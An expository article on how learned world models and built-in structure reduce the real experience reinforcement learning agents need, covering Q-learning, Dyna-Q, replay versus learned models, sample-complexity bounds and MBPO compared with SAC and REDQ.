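# Learned world models and built-in structure: how much experience they save in reinforcement learning

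## World models, real and imagined experience, and how sample efficiency is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards and, as Kaelbling, Littman and Moore put it in *Reinforcement Learning*, "through trial-and-error interactions with a dynamic environment". A simulated game can supply millions of trials overnight, but trials on a robot are hard to collect because robots are slow and break. There are two broad ways to reduce the number of trials needed. The agent can learn a model of its environment, called a world model, and plan or practise inside it. Or the designer can build in known facts about the environment, such as a law of motion or a symmetry, so that the agent does not have to discover them. How much experience either approach saves depends a good deal on what one counts.

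### A corridor with five squares

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Five squares stand in a column, with the middle three numbered 1 to 3 from the top. The agent starts on square 1 and can move up or down. The episode ends when it enters the top square, which gives no reward, or the bottom square, which gives a reward of 1. Every other move gives 0. The agent has to learn that moving down is the right choice.

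Each square is a state and each move is an action. The example is a Markov decision process, defined by a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, R(s, a) is the expected reward for that action, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that P and R depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In more realistic problems, the agent often cannot see the whole state. A robot's camera shows only what is in front of it, and the same view of a door could come from a dozen places in a building. The agent then has to work from an internal summary of what it has seen and done, which is called a latent state if it is compressed.

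A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy.

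The discount factor γ affects which moves the agent prefers. With γ = 0, only the move down from square 3 has any value, because no other move brings an immediate reward. With γ = 1, moving up from square 2 is worth exactly as much as moving down, since the agent can turn round and reach the goal later, so the values don't favour either move there. With γ = 0.9, the moves down from squares 3, 2 and 1 are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81, while moving up from square 2 is worth only 0.73, so the values favour the shortest route. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at each step, which means an agent with γ = 0.99 looks roughly a hundred steps ahead.

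### Learning the values by trial

Q-learning is the standard way to find these numbers without knowing P or R. The algorithm stores one estimate Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and η is the learning rate. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. If s′ ends the episode, the maximum is set to zero. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it takes a random one to keep exploring.

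In Murphy's run, all estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. The first episode wanders for five steps, and on the last one the estimate for moving down from square 3 becomes 1. No other estimate changes. The second episode goes straight down, and the same estimate for square 2 becomes 0.9. On the first step of the third episode, the ninth step overall, the estimate for square 1 becomes 0.81, and from then on moving down has the highest estimate in every square. The reward's effect on the estimates spreads back one square per episode, which matters little in a corridor but makes learning slow when the reward lies hundreds of steps away.

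Larger problems need a neural network in place of the table. Algorithms for these problems often use a replay buffer, which stores past transitions (s, a, r, s′) so that the algorithm can train on each one many times. Actor-critic methods are also common. They train a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic), and use the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a common actor-critic method that learns from a replay buffer and adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, which keeps the agent exploring.

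All of these are model-free, meaning the agent learns a policy or values from experience and never plans or practises using predictions of what its environment will do next.

### What a world model is and what it is for

A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that the term now also covers general-purpose simulators and large video generators. They list three properties that distinguish a world model from other predictors: it responds to specific actions, it can run for many steps on its own output, and its predictions are used to make decisions. The first property is essential for saving trials, because a video predictor that ignores the agent's actions cannot show what would happen if the agent took a different one.

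Many world models first compress the observation into a latent state, then predict the next latent state and the reward from it. A decoder that turns latent states back into images is optional.

A real step is one action taken in the actual environment, and an imagined step is one action simulated in the model. A sequence of either is a rollout. In most research the actual environment is itself a computer game or a physics simulator, but its steps still count as real because the agent did not learn the simulator and has to treat it as the world.

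In the corridor, the agent has seen every downward move once by the end of the first episode, after five real steps. A model fitted to those steps can already produce the chain from square 1 to the goal, and a few imagined updates fill in the values 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so the agent needs five real steps instead of nine. A replay buffer would save as many steps here by going over the five stored transitions again. In bigger worlds, a model can do more than a buffer, which can only return what happened. The model can also estimate, sometimes correctly, what would follow from an action the agent has not yet tried in a given state.

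Agents use a world model in three ways. One is to train on imagined experience, where the model generates rollouts and an ordinary model-free algorithm learns from them, often alongside real data. Dyna works this way. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton built it around a single process that alternates between the world and a learned model of it.

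Another way to use a world model is to search at the moment of acting. The agent imagines several action sequences from its current state, scores them by predicted reward, carries out the first action of the best one, observes the result and plans again. Murphy notes the advantage that a model learned without any reward can later be used with whatever reward the user chooses. However, the search requires computation at every step. With two possible actions and a horizon of ten steps, there are 1,024 sequences; with ten actions there are ten billion, so practical methods try only a sample.

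The remaining use of a model is to shape the agent's representation. Training a network to predict the next latent state and reward teaches it to keep the features of an observation that matter for what happens next. The agent can then learn its policy or values from those features without ever running the model forward. MR.Q, the agent in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learns a structured representation directly from data in this way, without planning or simulation. It is model-free by the definition above, even though its representation is trained by prediction.

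Definitions of "planning" vary. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) follows the textbook writers Sutton and Barto in defining it as any use of a model to produce or improve a policy, which includes training on imagined experience as well as search. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses "model-based planning" only for methods that plan actions with the learned model, and classifies policy learning from a model separately.

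Errors compound in both ways of planning, because a model that runs on its own output feeds each small mistake into the next prediction. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, a fifty-step rollout would be entirely right only about 60% of the time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* stresses that optimisation makes this worse. An algorithm that looks for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward will tend to find sequences whose reward the model overestimates. Replanning after every few real actions limits the damage but doesn't correct the model's errors.

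### Counting the cost

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. One could instead fix the number of samples and compare scores. Dorner prefers comparing sample counts because their ratio is easy to interpret, whereas there is no general way to tell whether twice the score is twice as good.

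Comparing scores after a fixed number of steps can give a very different result from comparing the steps needed to reach a target score. Suppose one agent reaches 500 points after 100,000 steps, while a second has 450 points by then and needs 400,000 steps to reach 500. The first agent's score is 11% higher at 100,000 steps, but it reaches 500 points in a quarter of the steps. Both figures are correct. When a learning curve is flat, a small gap in score becomes a large ratio of steps, and an author can change that ratio by choosing a different target. If the second agent learns slowly but ends up with a higher score, it will also reach some targets that the first never does.

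Papers also count steps in different units. *CURL* (2020), which tests a method for learning from images, gives its budget for Atari video games as 100,000 interaction steps. That is 400,000 environment steps, because each chosen action repeats four times. Comparing one paper's interaction steps with another's environment steps therefore gives an error of a factor of four. Murphy also warns that results vary a great deal from run to run. A single lucky run may reach the target long before the method reaches it reliably.

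Real steps are also only one of the bills. *FlashSAC* (2026) splits wall-clock time into the time the environment takes (stepping the simulator, storing data) and the time the algorithm takes (choosing actions, updating networks). A world model typically lowers the first by needing fewer steps and raises the second, since something has to train the model and run the rollouts. Which effect wins depends on how slow the environment is. Take two invented agents, one model-free and one with a world model that needs a tenth of the steps but fifty times the computation on each:

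| | Real steps | Computation per step | Total time, fast simulator (0.1 ms per step) | Total time, robot (50 ms per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent | 1,000,000 | 1 ms | 18 minutes | 14 hours |
| Agent with world model | 100,000 | 50 ms | 84 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The agent with the world model is ten times as sample-efficient in both columns, but it is still the worse choice on the simulator. Wall-clock time doesn't reliably measure computation either, because spreading the same work over more processors reduces the time it takes. Dorner describes how the number of frames used to train Atari agents grew enormously over a few years while training time fell, thanks to parallel simulators and better hardware.

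Pretraining data are the easiest input to leave out when measuring sample efficiency. An agent may start from a network already trained on an enormous amount of video or text, none of which appears in its count of real steps. Whether to count this data depends on the question. Someone who can download the network for free may fairly ignore it, but anyone claiming that one algorithm learns faster than another has to account for it.

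### Two senses of convergence

In a paper, "the algorithm converges" may mean that its estimates approach the right answer in the limit. Tabular Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the optimal values if the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair forever and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. This guarantee sets no limit on the number of steps, so it can hold even when learning is too slow to be practical.

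Even this can fail with neural networks. Murphy describes a classic counterexample by Baird with seven states, in which every reward is zero, so every state's true value is zero. Although the value estimate is just a weighted sum, learning from data gathered under a different policy makes its weights grow without bound.

The other, practical meaning of convergence is the number of real steps or episodes before the policy is close to the best achievable and stays there. Even in the corridor, one has to say what is converging. The policy is right from the ninth step, but the table of estimates is not complete until the fifteenth, when the agent first happens to move up from square 2 while square 1 has a useful estimate.

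Theorists also study sample efficiency in this practical sense, usually through regret, the shortfall against the optimal policy summed over all episodes. In *Is Q-Learning Provably Efficient?*, Rastogi, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) review a proof by Jin and colleagues for Q-learning with a bonus for rarely tried actions. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T total steps, regret grows no faster than about √(H³SAT) once T is large. No algorithm can guarantee better than about √(H²SAT), which the best model-based methods achieve. The two bounds differ by a factor of √H. Since average regret per step falls in proportion to 1/√T, Q-learning needs about H times as many steps for the same guarantee. So in small, fully visible worlds, the provable advantage of having a model is bounded and grows with the length of the episode.

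Nearly all the savings that researchers claim for world models and built-in structure are in how long an agent takes to get close to optimal performance. A guarantee of convergence in the limit is reassuring, but it does not shorten that time.

### Where the knowledge comes from

An agent that learns quickly has information that a slower agent still has to learn. The source of that information matters because each source has its own drawbacks.

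Built-in knowledge is whatever the designer fixes before training. For the corridor, it could be the rule that "down" always moves the agent one square down. In larger problems it may be an equation of motion, a division of the scene into objects, or a symmetry, meaning a change such as a rotation that leaves the problem the same. Building it in takes effort from the designer but no real steps from the agent, and it can be wrong.

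A designer can build in knowledge by adding a hint to the reward, which Murphy discusses as reward shaping. A careless hint can teach the wrong behavior. For example, an artificial reward for touching the ball may teach a football-playing agent to tap it repeatedly instead of trying to win. But if the hint has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the designer's guess at how good each state is, the best policy stays the same even when the guess is poor. In a table-based agent, adding this hint amounts to starting the value estimates at Φ instead of zero, so a good guess brings the agent close to the optimum sooner and a poor one slows it down.

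Knowledge learned during the task comes from the agent's own real steps. A world model trained from scratch belongs in this category because all its information about the environment comes from those steps. It reduces the number of trials the agent needs by getting more out of each one.

Pretrained knowledge comes from other data before the task begins. Zidan and colleagues cite Genie, a Google DeepMind system that learned to generate controllable virtual worlds from unlabelled internet video. When an agent starts from such a model, much of the learning has already happened. Many systems mix the sources, so a low count of real steps is not enough to tell whether the algorithm learned quickly or had less left to learn.

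## A maze agent that learns from imagined steps, and problems where the saving can be calculated

In the five-square corridor, a learned model cut the number of real steps from nine to five, and a replay buffer would have done the same. Both results carry over to larger mazes, and the second has led to a long argument about what a model adds. Dyna-Q, which Sutton described in 1990, is a natural agent to start with. It combines Q-learning with a world model that is just a table.

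### One real step, many imagined ones

Dyna-Q keeps two tables. One holds the estimates Q(s, a). The other is the model, which records, for each state and action, the reward and next state that followed the last time the agent tried that pair. On every real step the agent does four things:

1. It takes the action with the highest estimate in its current square, or occasionally a random one.
2. It corrects Q(s, a) with the Q-learning rule, using the reward and the new state.
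3. It writes that reward and new state into the model.
4. It repeats the following n times: pick at random a square it has visited and an action it has tried there, look up the outcome in the model, and correct that pair's estimate with the same Q-learning rule.

With n = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. A larger n takes more computation but no extra real steps. Each imagined step starts from a square the agent has really visited, so the model never runs on its own output and its errors can't compound.

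The standard textbook test is a grid of six rows and nine columns with 47 open squares. The shortest route from start to goal takes 14 moves. Entering the goal pays 1 and sends the agent back to the start, and every other move pays 0. The discount factor is 0.95, the learning rate is 0.1, and one action in ten is random. The first episode takes about 1,700 steps whatever n is, because until the agent has found the reward, every imagined update replaces a zero with a zero. After that the agents diverge:

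| Imagined steps per real step | Episodes to near-optimal play (average of 30 runs) |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 25 |
| 5 | about 5 |
| 50 | about 3 |

At the end of the first episode, only the estimate for the move into the goal is above zero, at 0.1. Without imagined steps, the second episode raises the estimate for the move before it to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095, and value keeps spreading back as slowly as it did in the corridor. With 50 imagined steps per real step, value spreads back during the second episode, while the agent is still wandering near the start. Some imagined steps update the estimates for moves into the square beside the goal, and later ones update those for moves into the squares around that one. By the end of the episode, the preferred moves reach almost back to the start, and the third episode completes the route.

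Choosing imagined steps at random is wasteful because, at first, only a few of the maze's roughly 185 pairs of square and action lead anywhere with a value above zero. Prioritized sweeping instead works backward from states whose values have just changed. On a grid of 3,277 squares, Q-learning took 531,000 real steps to converge, Dyna took 62,000 and prioritized sweeping took 28,000. Dyna made about three million updates before converging, nearly six times as many as Q-learning, and prioritized sweeping made about one million.

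The figures for the small maze overstate the benefit of planning. They count episodes, which leaves out the 1,700 steps that every agent, planning or not, takes in the first one. One-step Q-learning is also a weak baseline, since a model-free method that passes each reward back over several moves at once would close part of the gap.

### When the maze changes

A table of past outcomes is exactly right in a maze that never changes. Sutton also tested mazes that change, with the agent taking ten imagined steps for each real step.

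In one test, a short path was open for the first 1,000 steps, and then a wall closed it while a longer path opened elsewhere. The agent's model still contained the old path, so the agent followed it, ran into the wall, and corrected the false entries one by one. Imagined steps then updated the values of the other squares to reflect the blocked path. Dyna-Q reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. Dyna-AHC, a related system that stores its policy separately from its values, earned almost no reward after the change.

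The other test did the reverse, starting with only a long path and opening a shortcut after 3,000 steps while leaving the long path unchanged. Plain Dyna-Q never adapted. Its model still had a wall where the shortcut was, so every plan led the agent away from the one place where it could have found the error. More planning makes this worse, because it strengthens the agent's preference for the old route. A model that is too pessimistic can therefore stay wrong indefinitely, whereas the agent finds the errors in an overly optimistic model by following its plans.

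Sutton's remedy was a bonus for curiosity. If the agent last tried an action in the real maze τ steps ago, the update adds κ√τ to the reward, where κ is a small constant. The agent may also imagine actions it has never tried, assuming they give no reward and leave it where it is. Imagined steps spread the bonus backward like any other reward, so the agent can plan a long trip to a part of the maze it hasn't checked recently. With the bonus, Dyna-Q found the shortcut, but it collected reward slightly more slowly before the maze changed because it kept checking walls that were still there.

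### What a table of memories cannot add

Dyna-Q's model is close to a replay buffer that keeps one transition per state-action pair. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) bases an objection to learned models on this similarity. If a model matches every observed transition perfectly, and the agent uses it only to imagine single steps from states and actions it has observed, the updates are identical to those from replay. A real learned model is imperfect, so we should expect it to do a little worse than the buffer, and it takes more computation to run.

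They tested this in the textbook maze, with neural networks in place of both tables. One agent learned from a replay buffer and the other from a learned model. As the number of updates per real step went up, the total number of steps needed for 25 episodes fell in much the same way for both. The saving came from the extra updates, and it made little difference where the transitions came from. (They took the same argument to Atari games, which come later.)

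A learned model can even be less stable than replay. The paper's example is a two-state relative of Baird's counterexample in which every reward and every true value is zero. The value estimate is w in state 1 and 2w in state 2, where w is the only adjustable weight, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Each state leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, so the expected discounted value of the next state is 0.99 × 1.5w, or 1.485w. An update in state 1 moves the estimate w up towards 1.485w, and an update in state 2 moves the estimate 2w down towards the same number. If the agent updates both states equally often, the downward updates outweigh the upward ones and w shrinks to zero. But if more than about 68% of the updates are in state 1, w grows without limit.

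Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that uniform replay of whole episodes avoids divergence with a linear value estimate, because the buffer contains states in the same proportions as its transitions lead to them. A learned model, however, can predict moves into states that hardly appear in the buffer, and the agent then relies on the values of those states without ever correcting them. They also prove that divergence can happen in this case, but not that it usually does.

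A model may still be useful in ways a replay buffer can't copy. In a grid of four connected rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues let an agent search ahead from its current square before each move, and it took fewer steps over 100 episodes when it searched deeper. They also tried running a model backward to guess which state and action came before an observed state. Errors in a forward model can make the agent corrupt the value of a real state, whereas errors in a backward model affect the value of an imaginary state that may never occur. In their tests, the agent learned faster with the backward model than with the forward one. In the version without randomness, the backward model matched replay early on but ended slightly worse.

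### Predicting moves the agent never made

Good models and value networks both generalize beyond the buffer. If both can fill gaps in the data, it is not clear that a model's ability to generalize answers the objection or gives an agent a reason to use one.

Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, answer with a theorem about ruling things out. Imagine a learner that starts with a list of possible worlds, one of which is the true one, and then sees some transitions. There are two ways to narrow down the optimal values:

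- The model-based way is to cross out every world that contradicts the data, then compute the optimal values of each world that is left.
- The model-free way is to start from the optimal values of all the worlds on the list and cross out those that break the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′), on some observed transition. This is roughly what Q-learning does if it replays a fixed buffer until nothing changes.

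The model-based way never leaves more candidates than the model-free way, because if a world agrees with the data, its optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation on all its transitions, including the observed ones, and so pass both tests. For some lists of worlds, the model-based way leaves strictly fewer. If the list is tabular, meaning that it contains every possible assignment of next states to pairs, both ways leave the same candidates. Any values that pass the Bellman test then belong to some world on the list that also fits the data. We can construct that world by taking one that has those values and replacing its outcomes for the observed pairs with what the agent saw.

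So van Hasselt and colleagues are right about tables, but the advantage appears when the learner knows something about how the world is structured. Young and colleagues prove this with a small puzzle. The state consists of two bits and a counter that runs down from 2 to 0. There are three actions: one flips the first bit, one flips the second, and one changes nothing. The learner doesn't know what the actions do, but it knows that each bit's next value depends only on the action and that bit's current value. The episode gives a reward of 1 if both bits are on when the counter is at 0.

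If the learner sees each action once from "both off" and once from "both on", six transitions in all, it has seen how each bit responds to every action from both of its values. This determines the rules for every other state, so the learner can calculate the optimal values. Checking values against the Bellman equation on the same six transitions rules out much less. None of the transitions gives a reward, so the learner can keep the false belief that a state is worth nothing until the counter reaches 0 with both bits on. Under this belief, the states before and after each transition are all worth zero, and the equation holds. Yet from "both off" with the counter at 2, two flips earn the reward, so the true value is 1.

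The theorem assumes a deterministic world, a known reward function, a true world that is on the list, and two learners with the same starting knowledge. Neural networks meet none of these conditions exactly, and they have no built-in assumption that bits are independent. Young and colleagues therefore checked whether ordinary networks behave similarly.

The maze had three by three squares, with the goal in a corner. All agents trained on every possible move in every layout with a single wall. They also got varying amounts of data from the test layouts, which had two walls. One agent was a deep Q-network (DQN, Q-learning with a neural network) that replayed the data. Two others trained the same kind of network on imagined rollouts that started from states in the data, one with rollouts of one step and the other with rollouts of ten. An agent failed if, in at least one square of a test layout,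 most of its 30 runs preferred a wrong move.

| Data from the two-wall layouts | Replay | One-step model | Ten-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only the moves along the path to the goal | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only the moves from the farthest square | fails | fails | succeeds |
| None | fails | fails | fails |

The second row shows the model's benefit most clearly. In one square of a test layout, the correct move is right, but in every one-wall layout moving up is better there. The data include the correct move but no other move from that square, so the value network still rates up higher. Predicting the result of a move is easier, because it depends only on the agent's position and whether a wall blocks the next square, and the model can learn this rule from one-wall mazes. The agent can then imagine going up, find that it doesn't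 help, and correct its values. In the third row, the agent uses the ten-step model to imagine moves from the one known square along a path that is not in the data. These agents start rollouts only from stored states, so the layout in the last row, which has none, gets no rollouts. An agent that used its model to search when choosing each action would not have this limit.

### From fixed data to live learning

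Young and colleagues then let agents collect their own data in three larger environments, using either up to a million real steps or 100,000. They gave each agent the same number of updates, and the same number of real or imagined transitions in each update, so extra computation could not explain any difference between them.

In randomly generated mazes, and in a grid where the agent must switch on every button without stepping on one twice, a simple learned model beat replay once the problem was complex enough. Its lead was larger with 100,000 steps than with a million. A more elaborate model with a latent state made of categories did well with a million steps but much worse with 100,000, probably because its flexibility meant it needed more data to learn the right rule. These results compare scores after a fixed number of steps, so they don't show how many steps a model saves.

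The third environment, PanFlute, has n pipes of different lengths. Each action lights the bottom cell of one pipe, and the light climbs one cell per step. The agent gets a reward only when the top cells of all the pipes are lit together, which requires all n actions in a single correct order. With nine pipes, nine random actions succeed about once in 387 million tries. On the harder versions, agents with a learned model did better than an agent with a perfect one. The learned models predicted a small reward when most of the pipes were lit, and although the true reward was zero, this error guided the agent toward lighting them all. When the researchers froze models at different stages of training and used them to teach new agents, the agents taught by half-trained models learned to play well soonest. Accurate prediction therefore only partly explains an advantage over replay in such a task.

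The environments also helped the models by occasionally jumping to a rewarding state on their own, so that the agent could learn what a reward looks like before it could earn one. Without these jumps, the model-based agent generally did worse, and on PanFlute with a million steps, replay overtook it. A model can help an agent work out how to reach a reward again, but it is much less useful before the agent has seen one.

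As a check, the researchers also tested an open grid in which each square is just a separate label, so there was no structure to learn. The model fell further behind replay as the grid grew, consistent with the tabular part of the theorem. It could only memorize what the buffer already contained, and it did so imperfectly.

In *Leveraging Generic Problem Structure for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Young (2024) adds that replay can outperform a learned model in the long run even where structure exists. As the buffer fills, it becomes a nearly complete record of the world. If the model's network can't represent the world exactly, or training fails to find the best fit, the record eventually becomes more accurate than the model. A model's advantage is largest when data are scarce, and an agent can mix real and imagined transitions to get some of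 the benefits of each.

### Gaps that can be calculated

Theorists can sometimes calculate how many samples each approach needs. The cleanest results assume a generative simulator, which lets the learner pick any state and action and draw a next state from the true probabilities. This removes the problem of exploration, because the learner can sample from a state without first having to reach it.

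With such a simulator, the model-based method is simple. Draw the same number of samples for every pair, estimate each transition probability by its observed frequency, and solve the resulting model as if it were correct. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with a slight random change to the rewards, this finds a policy within ε of the best possible value from about

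|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and logarithmic factors are left out. No method can do better in the worst case. The estimated model doesn't even have to be accurate. With 1,000 states and 10 actions there are ten million transition probabilities, but at γ = 0.99 the guarantee begins to apply at about one million samples, again without the logarithms. Many errors in single probabilities have little effect on which policy is best.

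For plain Q-learning, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, show that the corresponding number is

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

Here ε, which is below 1, is the largest error in any estimate Q(s, a). Planning in an estimated model also reaches this accuracy at the cubic rate. The ratio between the two formulas is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. This ratio ignores constants and logarithms, so it describes how the gap grows and does not predict that a given program will need 100 times as much data. It is also a worst case, since the proof that Q-learning can't do better uses a specially built problem with four states and two actions.

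The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the maximum in the Q-learning rule. When estimates are noisy, the highest is probably too high, and the rule passes the overestimate on to earlier states. The same paper shows that the factor disappears when there is only one action, and so no maximum to take.

The factor of 100 also disappears with a better algorithm. Wainwright's variance-reduced Q-learning, which lowers the noise in the updates, reaches the cubic rate for ε below 1 without estimating any transition probabilities. So the factor of 100 is the gap between planning and plain Q-learning, not between planning and all model-free methods. Plain Q-learning in this analysis uses each sample once and discards it. An agent that stored all the samples and replayed them until its estimates stopped changing would reach the same values as planning in the estimated model, as van Hasselt and colleagues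 argued.

Most agents have no generative simulator and must explore. For them, Q-learning's regret is higher than that of the best model-based methods by the factor of √H from the opening section, where H is again the number of steps per episode. But in the comparison by Rastogi and colleagues, the model-based algorithms store on the order of S²AH numbers, while Q-learning stores on the order of SAH. With 10,000 states, the model-based algorithms need 10,000 times as much memory.

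All these results treat the world as a table. Structure changes the calculation of how much experience is needed. One example is the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem on which Tu and Recht (2019) compared the two approaches. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the controls, x′ = Ax + Bu, usually with some noise, and the cost is quadratic. Suppose there are ten state variables and two controls, the cost function is known, and there is no noise. The matrices A and B then contain 120 unknown numbers. Each real step reveals all ten variables of the next state and so gives ten equations. Twelve sufficiently varied steps therefore determine the model, and a standard calculation then gives the best policy.

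Under any fixed linear policy, Q is a quadratic function of the 12 variables, with 78 coefficients. A model-free learner that uses this fact gets one Bellman equation from each step, so it needs 78 steps to evaluate a policy. In general, for n state variables and m controls, learning the model takes n + m steps and evaluating a policy without a model takes (n + m)(n + m + 1)/2, so the ratio grows with the size of the system. Noise raises both counts, and the argument depends on the dynamics being linear.

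The gap can also be exponential. Young adapts an example from Sun and colleagues (2019) that works like a combination lock. The agent enters a code of M digits by going left or right M times. The lock then shows which digits were correct, and the episode ends, with a reward of 1 if all were correct. The agent knows how the lock works, including that it checks each digit separately, but doesn't know the code.

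An agent that uses this knowledge needs only one attempt to learn the code. It sees which digits were wrong, changes them, and earns the reward in every later episode. An agent that learns only from values gets a reward of 0 for every wrong code, whether one digit was wrong or all of them, so each failed attempt rules out only the code it tried. With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 codes, and this agent needs about half a million attempts on average. For any number of episodes and any probability below 1, a long enough code will keep the agent from earning any reward for that many episodes with at least that probability.

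The result depends heavily on what counts as model-free. Sun and colleagues define a model-free algorithm as one whose only information about a state is the optimal values it would have in each possible world. "One digit wrong" and "all digits wrong" are both worth 0 in every possible world, so an agent that fits this definition can't tell them apart. Many agents that never plan don't have this limit. MR.Q, for example, trains its representation to predict the next latent state, so it can learn from the kind of feedback that the definition rules out. The lock shows how much an agent can lose by learning from values alone, but an agent can avoid that loss without running a model forward.

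## Short imagined rollouts for simulated walkers: MBPO and its failures

A walking robot's state is a list of real numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. The robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a table of past outcomes is no use. To learn from imagined steps, the agent needs networks that predict what happens in states it hasn't visited, and those predictions will always be somewhat wrong. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) asked how far an agent should rely on them. In answer, they proposed model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which trains soft actor-critic (SAC) on short imagined rollouts.

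The MBPO experiments used simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a standard physics engine in this field. Hopper is a single leg, Walker2d is a pair of legs confined to a plane, Ant has four legs, and Humanoid has arms and legs roughly like a person's. The reward is mainly for moving forward without falling.

### Seven models and many short rollouts

MBPO's world model is an ensemble of seven networks, each trained on its own random resample of the real transitions. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state and the reward, so it can represent noise in the outcome. Disagreement between the networks indicates a lack of data, because their predictions differ more where real transitions are scarce. MBPO picks one of the networks at random for every imagined step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit a single network's mistake.

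Training repeats the following loop, with the ensemble refitted at intervals to all the real data so far:

1. Take one real step with the current policy and store the transition.
2. Draw 400 stored states at random and, from each, run the current policy for k imagined steps.
3. Update SAC 20 to 40 times on the imagined transitions.

With k = 1, this is Dyna with networks in place of tables. Several earlier methods started their imagined rollouts where a real episode starts, so a 1,000-step task needed 1,000-step rollouts, and some researchers shortened the tasks to cope. When rollouts branch from stored states, their length no longer depends on the length of the task, so the agent can practise the end of a long run without first imagining the beginning.

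### How long a rollout should be

Janner and colleagues looked for a guarantee of the form "the true return is at least the return in the model, minus a penalty". For rollouts that branch from real states and last k steps, their penalty simplifies to

2 r_max [ γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

where r_max is the largest reward, ε_π measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error per step under the new policy. The first term shrinks as k grows, because longer rollouts show more of what the new policy would do. The second term grows, because every imagined step adds error.

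Lengthening the rollout from k to k + 1 steps lowers the first term by γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ) and raises the second by ε_m / (1 − γ). The extra step therefore lowers their sum as long as ε_m is smaller than γᵏ ε_π. If the model's error is half the policy change and γ is 0.99, the best length is 69 steps.

The agent can only measure the model's error on data from the old policy. If we assume the worst about how this error grows as the policy changes, the error under the new policy is the old error plus 2ε_π. That is always more than ε_π, so even the first imagined step adds more error than it removes. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model at all.

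Janner and colleagues measured how fast the model's error grows as the policy changes, instead of assuming a rate. They trained models on one policy's data and tested them on policies that differed from it more and more. The error rose, but more slowly for models trained on more data. When the measured error is low enough, the formula gives a best rollout length above zero. This again justifies using the model, but the justification depends on how well networks were observed to generalize on these tasks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere.

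In practice, short rollouts worked best. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened them from 1 step to 15 during training, but using single-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still accurate enough to use but gave worse results than shorter ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

### The saving over SAC, and a rival without a model

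On Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It learned Hopper from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time movement and Walker2d from 40 minutes. Its final scores roughly matched those of the best model-free methods, a level earlier model-based agents had often failed to reach.

Janner and colleagues also tested whether the model was responsible for MBPO's faster learning. They ran SAC on Hopper with as many updates per real step as MBPO but no imagined data, and this version learned only marginally faster than ordinary SAC.

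*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) weakened that evidence for the model by showing what goes wrong when SAC makes so many updates. With 20 updates per step, SAC's value estimates became much too high for some actions and much too low for others, and it learned poorly on Ant and Humanoid. The paper's method, REDQ, keeps ten value networks and computes each update's target from the lower of two estimates, from networks picked at random. It has no world model and replays only real transitions.

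| Task and target score | Real steps, SAC | Real steps, REDQ | Length of the whole MBPO run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 3,500 | 933,000 | 116,000 | 125,000 |
| Walker2d, 3,500 | 440,000 | 141,000 | 300,000 |
| Ant, 5,000 | 771,000 | 153,000 | 300,000 |
| Humanoid, 5,000 | 945,000 | 255,000 | 300,000 |

The last column gives MBPO's budget, not the point at which it reached the target. On average over the four tasks, REDQ's score was 1.4 times MBPO's halfway through that budget and 1.1 times MBPO's at the end. MBPO also took about 75% longer to run than REDQ. The tenfold saving on Ant depends on the target score, since SAC passed 5,000 points on that task after 771,000 steps, only 2.6 times the length of MBPO's run.

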